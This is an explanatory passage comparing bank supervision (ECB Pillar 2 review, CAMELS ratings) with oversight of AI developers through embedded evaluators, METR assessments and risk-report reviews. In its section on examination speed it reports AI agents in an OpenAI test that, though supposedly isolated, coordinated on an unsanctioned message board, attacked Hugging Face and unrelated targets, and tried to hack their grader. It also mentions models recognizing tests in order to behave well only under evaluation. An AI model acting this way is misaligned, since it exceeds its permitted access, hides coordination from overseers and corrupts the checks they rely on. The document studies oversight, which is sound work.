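Examiners would seldom need a company's training data, though they might want it if they suspected tampering. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an examiner checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon probably doesn't need to see them. But an examiner who wants to know how quickly AI is speeding up AI research has to see how the research is done.

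Even with full legal access, examiners would depend on the company to organize the material. A developer produces far more logs than any team could read, so it could hide an awkward fact by handing over everything. The records may also be incomplete. Banks require staff to discuss business only on company email and messaging services so that supervisors can read the messages later, but colleagues can still talk in person. Asking several people the same question, as bank examiners do, would help, and so would the developer's knowledge that an evasive answer may bring a longer investigation.

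### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), soon after Amodei had promised to bring in such evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test the models and try to defeat their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Embedded evaluators are meant to observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and using them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, which makes the evaluator an important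 customer.

A smaller team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, followed. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving the team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an outside evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong and should not own shares in the company.

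METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had less freedom before. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days to test the model remotely. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but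 did not block or redact it.

The fullest results so far came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to reach either judgment from published test scores.

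OpenAI has also given METR access to its systems for particular projects. It joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot that examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed all four over the same month, much as bank supervisors do in a horizontal examination. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR later investigated OpenAI's security incident. The White House Accord requires OpenAI to hire an external auditor, but it does not require OpenAI to give that auditor the continuing access METR has at Anthropic.

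*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a September newsletter post, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Six people is a small team by banking standards, less than a third of the New York Fed's average for a large firm when risk specialists are counted. The point about authority is more serious. A bank cannot end its supervision because it dislikes the findings, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access and face only some embarrassment. METR's November work does suggest that a small team can learn a lot while the company cooperates.

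### Examining a company that changes every few months

The OpenAI incident shows that even the people running AI systems can be slow to understand what those systems are doing. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its meaning until July, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei notes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their assigned task and also tried to hack the system that graded them.

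Little lasting harm came of it, but two months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 on June 9. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1, twelve weeks after Mythos 5. A bank-style examination of six to twelve weeks, begun the day Mythos 5 came out, might have ended just as its successor arrived. Banks often then need a year or more to correct the problems examiners find. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

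Written assessments also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to July 15. Mowshowitz thinks that gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's review of the report came out in November, almost four months after July 15. Its conclusion that the risk had been low in July was useful, but the public could not learn from it whether the risk was still low.

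Supervisors could shorten the delay by relying less on formal examinations. Under one proposal for banks, software would check routine requirements, examiners would follow each bank's own risk reports, and only the most serious questions would get a full examination. Supervisors would also revise their priorities continuously instead of once a year. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly receive alerts from a developer's internal monitoring systems as they occur.

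More data would not have been enough at OpenAI, though, because the company already had the data. Automated monitoring works well in US securities markets because every trade is reported in a standard form and software can look for known kinds of manipulation. There was no standard form for reporting a message board set up by AI agents. OpenAI needed someone whose job was to keep asking about the strange traffic until there was an answer. An examiner looking for changes from one week to the next might have done that. But an outsider might not have understood the traffic any sooner than the engineers did, and an examiner following several projects might have accepted their first explanation.

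Examining how a developer handles warnings may be more practical than examining its models, which change every few months. The people who review alerts, the deadline for explaining them and the authority to stop a test change less often. In April, an examiner could have checked whether OpenAI had made someone responsible for explaining unexplained traffic by a deadline, without foreseeing what the agents would do in July. The finding would have remained useful after the next model appeared. The Federal Reserve also approaches banks this way, but a sound procedure does not guarantee that staff will recognize something they have never seen before.

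Governments could also make developers wait. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests would leave time for a full examination like those banks undergo. Anthropic's 14-day version would leave time for a quick test like the one METR ran on Mythos 5.1, but probably not for much investigation of anything it found.

### Keeping secrets and checking the examiners

Every examiner with access to a developer's secrets is another person a thief could deceive or bribe. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

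The usual remedy is for examiners to inspect sensitive material at the firm. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's equipment, and a government supervisor could study a model's weights in the same way. Supervisors can also collect fewer documents, as US bank agencies are now trying to do. These measures greatly reduce what a thief could steal from the supervisor's computers, but they do little to stop a dishonest examiner. An examiner with an employee's access could do roughly as much harm as an employee, so examiners would need the same background checks and restrictions as the company's most trusted staff.

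Confidentiality would probably make AI researchers as candid with examiners as it makes bankers, but it also makes it hard for the public to tell a good supervisor from a lucky one. If a bank has a year without trouble, its examiners may have corrected a dangerous weakness or failed to notice it, and the public can't tell which because the examiners' letters are secret. Eisenbach and colleagues wrote their account partly because this secrecy had left outsiders unsure what supervisors did from day to day.

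METR's arrangement is a compromise. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is more than they learn about a bank, but they still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

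Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that confidential review of the evidence is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, which other experts can't correct without seeing the evidence. Bank examiners face less of this difficulty because they share methods built up over decades. Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything because some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

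How much can safely be published seems to depend on the subject. The spring pilot was about how AI agents might misbehave inside the four companies, and METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. The November study was about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and the best evidence for that was also what a competitor would most like to have. A law could reasonably presume that evidence about dangerous behavior should be public, while leaving more room for secrecy about research methods.

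When material has to stay secret, a second body could check the supervisor's work. Wills lists peer review by other organizations among the ways to keep supervisors honest, and these reviewers could read the supervisor's files without publishing them. Repeatable tests would also help, because another team could run them and compare results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said such tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Hugging Face, which was the target of OpenAI's agents in July, is now in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.

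## How supervisors review a firm's own risk assessment

Each year a large bank gives its supervisor its own estimate of the capital it needs, and the supervisor looks for risks the bank has missed or underestimated. If the supervisor disagrees with the estimate, it can raise the bank's capital requirement. Outsiders have begun to review AI developers' risk reports in much the same way, but they have no comparable requirement to raise.

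### The three pillars

Since 2004 the Basel Committee has arranged its standards in three "pillars". Pillar 1 uses the risk-weight formula to set minimum capital. A bank's risk-weighted assets are its weighted assets plus allowances for trading losses and for failures such as fraud. Its capital must be at least 8% of that total, and its common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, must be at least 4.5%.

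Pillar 2 covers risks that the formula misses. Suppose two banks have each lent €10 billion to companies of similar credit quality, one to a thousand firms in many industries and the other to twenty makers of car parts. Under the formula, both must hold roughly the same capital. But one bad year for carmakers could ruin the second bank, so its supervisor can use Pillar 2 to require it to hold more.

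Pillar 3 requires banks to publish their capital and main risks in standard tables. Investors can then compare banks and demand a higher return from the riskier ones.

### From the bank's estimate to the supervisor's number

In the euro area, Pillar 2 begins with the bank's internal capital adequacy assessment. The bank lists its important risks, including those the formula doesn't cover, and estimates how much it could lose on each. It also projects its capital at least three years ahead, both under expected conditions and in a severe downturn. The board then signs a statement on whether the bank has enough capital.

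A team of European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors challenges the bank's assessment of its own risks. They check whether the bank has left out a risk, and they compare its estimates with those of similar banks and with their own calculations. Banks and supervisors commonly disagree about diversification. Banks often assume that their businesses won't all lose money at once, which lowers their estimate of total risk, but supervisors point to past crises in which many businesses lost money together.

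The team then scores four elements from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk): the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital, and its risks to liquidity. The governance score covers, for example, whether directors question the managers and whether risk staff can overrule the people making the loans. A poor score can raise the capital requirement, although no formula converts weak governance into an amount of capital. The bank sees a draft decision and can object before the ECB makes it final.

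For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the ECB's average figures for 2026 imply roughly these amounts of common equity:

| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 4.5% | €4.5 billion |
| Pillar 2 requirement | about 1.2% | €1.2 billion |
| Buffers set by general rules | about 4.4% | €4.4 billion |
| Pillar 2 guidance | about 1.1% | €1.1 billion |
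| Total | about 11.2% | €11.2 billion |

The first three layers are binding, and a bank that falls into its buffers faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. The ECB expects the bank to hold the guidance on top of these layers. If supervisors decided that this bank's governance justified a Pillar 2 requirement of 1.7% instead of 1.2%, the bank would need another €500 million of common equity.

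The guidance comes mainly from stress tests, in which every bank calculates its losses in the same imaginary recession, under the same basic rules. If the recession would cut our bank's capital ratio from 14% to 10%, supervisors can compare that fall with those at other banks, which they can't easily do when each bank invents its own downturn. In Europe the banks still run the calculations on their own models, so supervisors have to challenge those results too.

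### Slow, opaque and sometimes lenient

The ECB publishes most banks' Pillar 2 requirements but not their scores or its full reasoning, so outsiders can see that a bank has to hold more capital without knowing exactly why. The process is also slow, since a bank's condition at the end of one year largely determines a requirement that takes effect a year later.

In a 2023 report on the supervision of credit risk, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had not raised requirements in proportion to the risks. For riskier banks, supervisors tended to set requirements in the lower part of the range that their own method allowed. This means supervisors could identify a risk and had a requirement they could raise, but still did not raise it enough. The auditors also thought the ECB was too slow to escalate when banks did not fix weaknesses.

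In the same year, a group of outside experts told the ECB that it relied too much on capital requirements and should make more use of its other powers, such as ordering a bank to improve its controls. In 2024 the ECB announced reforms along those lines. Supervisors no longer examine every element in equal depth each year, decisions are meant to be shorter and issued sooner, and a simpler method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement was due to begin with the 2026 review. The faster process means that supervisors may take longer to examine a risk outside the year's priorities.

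### Risk reports and their reviewers

An AI developer's safety framework is its own policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would need. In its risk report, the developer argues that its current models are acceptably safe. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that early versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause in certain circumstances, and that a rewrite in February 2026 replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. This change makes it more important for someone to check the reports.

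Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organized so that a reviewer can challenge its claims one at a time. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

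Outside review has already changed one of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published an updated review that took them into account alongside the original. Banks and their supervisors go through similar rounds of review and revision, but in private.

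In their October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

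If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion doesn't carry over to the next, more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues also had only the report, whereas a bank supervisor with such doubts would normally ask for the monitoring records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR saw internal records for its November assessment. Its staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

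METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate covered only tasks with answers that can be graded, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

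- In the main analysis, it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

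METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI working on its own was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason not to use a developer's impressions in place of measurement.

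Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models alone. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. An overseer who saw only released products could therefore have missed the acceleration or noticed it later.

METR also compared what Anthropic had said in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have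 been more informative. The public wording was not necessarily false, but it gave readers less reason to worry than Anthropic's own staff had.

Much of the evidence that would settle such questions is still secret. Bot Mutiny lists what was withheld: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

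Anthropic also controlled the scope. Partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. That division is one of the few aspects of a safety program that an outsider could quantify. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the member's work. A bank supervisor would have a legal right to the data, though job offers from supervised firms are a familiar problem in banking too.

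### A reviewer with no number to raise

METR's challenge over the factor of two was much like an ECB team's challenge to a bank's capital estimate. Our example bank must find €500 million in capital if the ECB team wins the argument, but no rule imposed a consequence when METR won, or at least made the better case.

Anthropic's framework contains thresholds, including one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding from the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A threshold can show that a company has entered a more dangerous period, but not how much additional protection a reviewer should demand.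 In this case, the company also wrote the threshold and decided when it applied.

The wording of risk reports makes this harder. Suppose two reviewers agree that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, but one takes that to mean 60% and the other 80%. The first is accepting a 40% chance of failure, twice what the second is accepting. Better scores on alignment benchmarks don't resolve this uncertainty because, as Cotra notes, developers may have trained their models to do well on those benchmarks. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

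### An attempt to build a Pillar 1 for AI

Mehta tries to supply the missing number by using three measures to decide how many safeguards a model needs when its developer uses it internally. This half of the proposal resembles Pillar 1. The other half resembles "macro-prudential" oversight, which looks for dangers that build up across a whole industry, such as many banks holding the same bad asset. The AI counterpart would be several developers whose models share a weakness. Mehta proposes that developers report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to teams with plans ready.

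The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access) for each group of testers

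A company's own team scores low on independence, and testers who can only send the model questions score low on access. The third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that figure by the agent's scores for autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the reviewer uses the top of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. The agent also falls short on testing, with 1,680 hours that count as only 588 after weighting, against a minimum of 1,000, and on robustness, with a score of 0.62 against a minimum of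 0.75. The developer must therefore stop the agent from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, tighten its isolation from the network, and give it no new users or tools.

One advantage of this approach is that the developer loses something by keeping information secret, whereas in METR's case Anthropic loses only some credibility through redactions. The approach also produces a specific set of restrictions that both sides can check.

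Mehta calls the thresholds illustrative and the access weights placeholders, and reports no experiments. Calibrating them would be difficult. At the bottom of the same ranges, the agent's ECAR would be 1.65 × 10²⁵, so two honest reviewers could differ almost fourfold. Mehta would give reviewers standard tables for assigning the factors, much as Basel limits how far banks' own models can reduce their risk-weighted assets (to no less than 72.5% of the standard calculation). Tables would make reviewers agree more often, but wouldn't show that the agreed figure reflected the actual danger. Regulators could base banks' risk weights on long records of loan defaults, but no comparable record of AI catastrophes exists.

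The relative scales cause another problem. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the agent's autonomy score would halve and its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵. The agent would leave the strictest tier even though it had not changed and the industry had become more dangerous. Mehta presents the moving scale as an advantage and adds an index that tightens requirements when the whole industry advances quickly. But the index relies chiefly on ECAR, in which the leader's autonomy is always 1, so it would mostly track growth in compute. METR found that faster growth in compute was not behind Anthropic's acceleration. Counting better algorithms as "effective" compute would help, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress. Mehta's index also includes benchmark trends and warning results from dangerous-capability tests, and it would probably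 have to depend mainly on those to detect such an acceleration.

The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July were supposedly isolated, so their reach score and ECAR would both have been close to zero until the break-in. Mehta partly addresses this by giving highly capable models a minimum reach score, but the minimum would have to be large to have put those agents in a strict tier.

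The testing measure is easier to calculate and to satisfy with little effort. Mehta's developer is 412 weighted hours short. Its own staff, with an independence weight of 0.3, could make that up in about 1,370 hours, or less than four weeks for ten people. Mehta would discount repeated tests, which would slow them down. METR's November work took roughly 1,100 hours but might not count, because METR was studying the company's research, not attacking a model. The robustness score would be least reliable for a model that recognizes tests, since the model could behave well in all of them.

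A bank's capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, including causes nobody foresaw. Even well-calibrated measures for AI developers would lack this property, the most useful one capital has, because an hour of testing helps only if the tester looks in the right place. Mehta accepts several related limits: AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, investors don't continuously reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's, and no central bank can step in after a failure. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers might give false assurance, and says a pilot should test them before anyone relies on them. The proposed exercises would show whether companies and officials respond faster to a simulated incident, but not whether 5 × 10²⁵ is the right threshold for the strictest tier.

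A supervisor could still act without such a formula. Bank supervisors also use Pillar 2 to order better controls or restrict a business, and the ECB's outside experts wanted them to do this more. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low mainly because the models were limited, so a supervisor with legal powers could require a new assessment before the developer used a substantially more capable model internally. Anthropic's benchmark index could serve as the trigger. It is too imprecise to measure how dangerous a model is, but it would only need to indicate when the last review was out of date.

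## Supervisory ratings and the rating of management

Bank supervisors have no formula for a bank's overall safety either. They sum up their examination findings in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, and a poor rating can raise a bank's costs and stop it from expanding. US agencies rate more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions this way, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The system is called CAMELS after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

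### How examiners reach a rating

Examiners rate each component from 1 to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies coordinate their examinations, described the system in a May 2026 Federal Register notice. For capital, examiners ask whether the bank has enough for the risks it takes, which may be more than the legal minimum. For asset quality, they look at how likely its loans and investments are to lose money. The other financial components cover whether the bank's profits will last, whether it can meet demands for cash, and how badly a change in interest rates or other market prices could hurt it.

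The composite ratings have these meanings:

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with components generally rated 1 or 2 | None needed |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, generally with no component worse than 3 | Limited and informal |
| 3 | Some cause for concern, generally with no component worse than 4; failure unlikely | Closer supervision, possibly enforcement |
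| 4 | Failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement in most cases |
| 5 | Failure highly probable | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help |

Examiners do not simply average the component ratings to get the composite. Suppose a bank gets a 1 for capital, asset quality and earnings, a 2 for management and market risk, and a 4 for liquidity. Its average is about 1.8, but a 4 on any component normally rules out a composite of 2. A bank that runs out of cash can fail within days, however good its loans are. Examiners can give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank.

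Management is the hardest component to quantify. Examiners consider how well the directors oversee the managers, whether internal controls suit the bank's business, whether accurate reports reach managers in time, and whether audits are good enough to find problems. They also look for conflicts of interest and for a single person who dominates the bank. Under the version of the rating system in use since 1996, they also consider how the bank has responded to earlier recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

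For example, auditors at two banks with identical accounts might discover that traders can alter the records of their own trades. One bank fixes this within a month, while the other still has not fixed it after two years. Neither has lost any money, so they would receive the same ratings on the financial components, but an examiner could reasonably give the first a 2 for management and the second a 3.

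### The Federal Reserve's rating of large firms

CAMELS applies to banks, and the Federal Reserve has a separate rating system, adopted in 2018, for the largest companies that own them. It covers most US holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets and foreign banks' US holding companies with at least $50 billion.

The Federal Reserve's notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three components: capital planning, liquidity risk management, and governance and controls. Supervisors grade each as "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2", and don't assign a composite rating. A Deficient-1 means weaknesses put the firm's future soundness at significant risk but don't yet materially threaten its present condition.

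### What a low rating costs

The FDIC charges banks with worse ratings more for deposit insurance. Its pricing formula takes a weighted average of the CAMELS components, with capital and management each counting for 25%, asset quality for 20% and the other three for 10% each. A one-point downgrade for management therefore raises the average two and a half times as much as one for liquidity.

A banking company can also lose its legal status as "well managed" because of a low rating. To qualify, a bank needs a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least a satisfactory rating for management, so a 3 for management disqualifies it even if its finances are excellent. Well-managed companies get faster decisions on some applications. If they also have enough capital, they can enter businesses such as securities underwriting and buy certain financial firms without asking the Federal Reserve first.

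The Federal Reserve compared the growth of large firms before and after they lost this status between 2020 and 2025. Their assets grew by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and about 1.1% in the year after. Firms that kept the status throughout averaged about 6.7% a year. The restrictions may explain part of the slowdown, but the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the problems behind the downgrade, or the work of fixing them, could also have caused it.

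### How accurate and consistent the ratings are

These consequences are easier to justify if ratings contain information that a reader of the bank's accounts would miss. The FFIEC's review of the research suggests that they do, citing Correia and colleagues (2025) for the finding that ratings have been more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet measures alone.

That advantage may not last long after an examination. In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared ratings with a statistical model that used only banks' financial reports. The model usually predicted better than the ratings whether a bank would survive once more than a quarter or two had passed since its last examination. But tests like this may understate what examiners know, because a low rating brings closer supervision, which may save some of the banks that examiners expected to fail.

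The rating also depends on who gives it. Federal and state examiners take turns examining certain state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance by rule, so neither can choose the easier cases. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares their ratings of the same banks and finds that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

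Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and a lack of resources may have contributed. State and federal examiners used the same written scale, so sharing definitions was not enough to make their ratings consistent.

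### The dispute over management

Banks complain that the management rating is subjective and that examiners let faulty paperwork outweigh sound finances. The agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 partly supports them, since management appeared to influence the composite rating more than any other component did, particularly in recent years. This is to be expected, because under the 1996 text, examiners are supposed to give management "special consideration".

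The Federal Reserve saw a similar mismatch at large firms. In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 large firms it rated did not have "well managed" status. Yet in the previous quarter, firms without that status had capital ratios about three percentage points higher, on average, than those with it. The Federal Reserve took this as a sign that the ratings might not reflect firms' financial condition.

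Defenders of the management rating reply that governance fails before money is lost. Rossi (2026) argued in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. One commenter on the Federal Reserve's proposal also pointed out that Congress separately requires firms to be well capitalized and well managed. This seems right insofar as a management rating that merely followed capital would give supervisors no new information. But it doesn't show that examiners were picking the right weaknesses, and another commenter thought that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had focused on minor management issues and missed larger financial ones.

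The Federal Reserve changed its system first, by a six-to-one vote in November 2025 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Since January 2026, a large firm can have one Deficient-1 and still count as well managed. The Federal Reserve also no longer presumes that a Deficient-1 will lead to enforcement action. It estimated that the group of 17 firms would shrink to 14, or to 10 if it counted only the holding companies' own ratings. *Fed's new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* reported that the share of firms classed as not well managed could be the lowest since at least 2020. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the change, wrote in his dissent that it would weaken oversight of large banks and make the banking system more vulnerable (Federal Reserve, 2025).

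Some commenters thought the change was illegal, because the law requires a satisfactory management rating "if such a rating is given". The Federal Reserve answered that the governance and controls rating is not a management rating, since all three components cover aspects of management. That may be legally correct, but it means a firm can now be "well managed" while its governance is rated deficient.

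In May 2026, the FFIEC proposed changes to CAMELS that would remove the "special consideration" for management. Examiners could generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness created "material financial risk" to the bank. Unreliable financial reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or serious lawbreaking could also justify such a rating. The proposal would delete succession planning and responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the list of factors examiners consider.

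Under that test, the bank that left its trading records open to tampering for two years might well keep its rating of 2, unless the examiner could show that the danger was already material. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that "material financial risk" was ambiguous. The industry still wanted the agencies to go further, asking for sharper limits on downgrades and possibly no management rating at all, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

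The agencies conceded in the proposal that banks might neglect controls that no longer affected their ratings, and that the ratings might become less informative, though they thought this unlikely. A threshold is a reasonable way to stop trivial paperwork problems from lowering a rating. Deleting responsiveness is harder to defend, because an examiner can check against a list whether a bank has fixed what it was told to fix. Few other parts of management can be checked this way, so leaving it out could make the rating more subjective.

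Scott's *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (2026) proposes instead that regulators and others agree on what evidence and metrics should count. That could reduce the kind of inconsistency that Agarwal and colleagues found. But examiners who must follow a detailed method may stop exercising the judgment that makes them useful, as Tarullo warns about efforts to systematize supervision in general.

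The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS on December 4. They keep the system's basic structure, focus the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks, and take effect only as each agency adopts them. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing system until it adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

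### Private scorecards for AI developers

No government rates AI developers in this way, but private groups do. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest overall grade, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that could match or surpass people.

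The panel works from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. It can see whether a company has published a policy for reporting safety concerns, but not how the company treated employees who used it. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more, which is useful to the public but may not make its models safer. A bank examiner would read the same policy and then ask for records of how the company handled each report.

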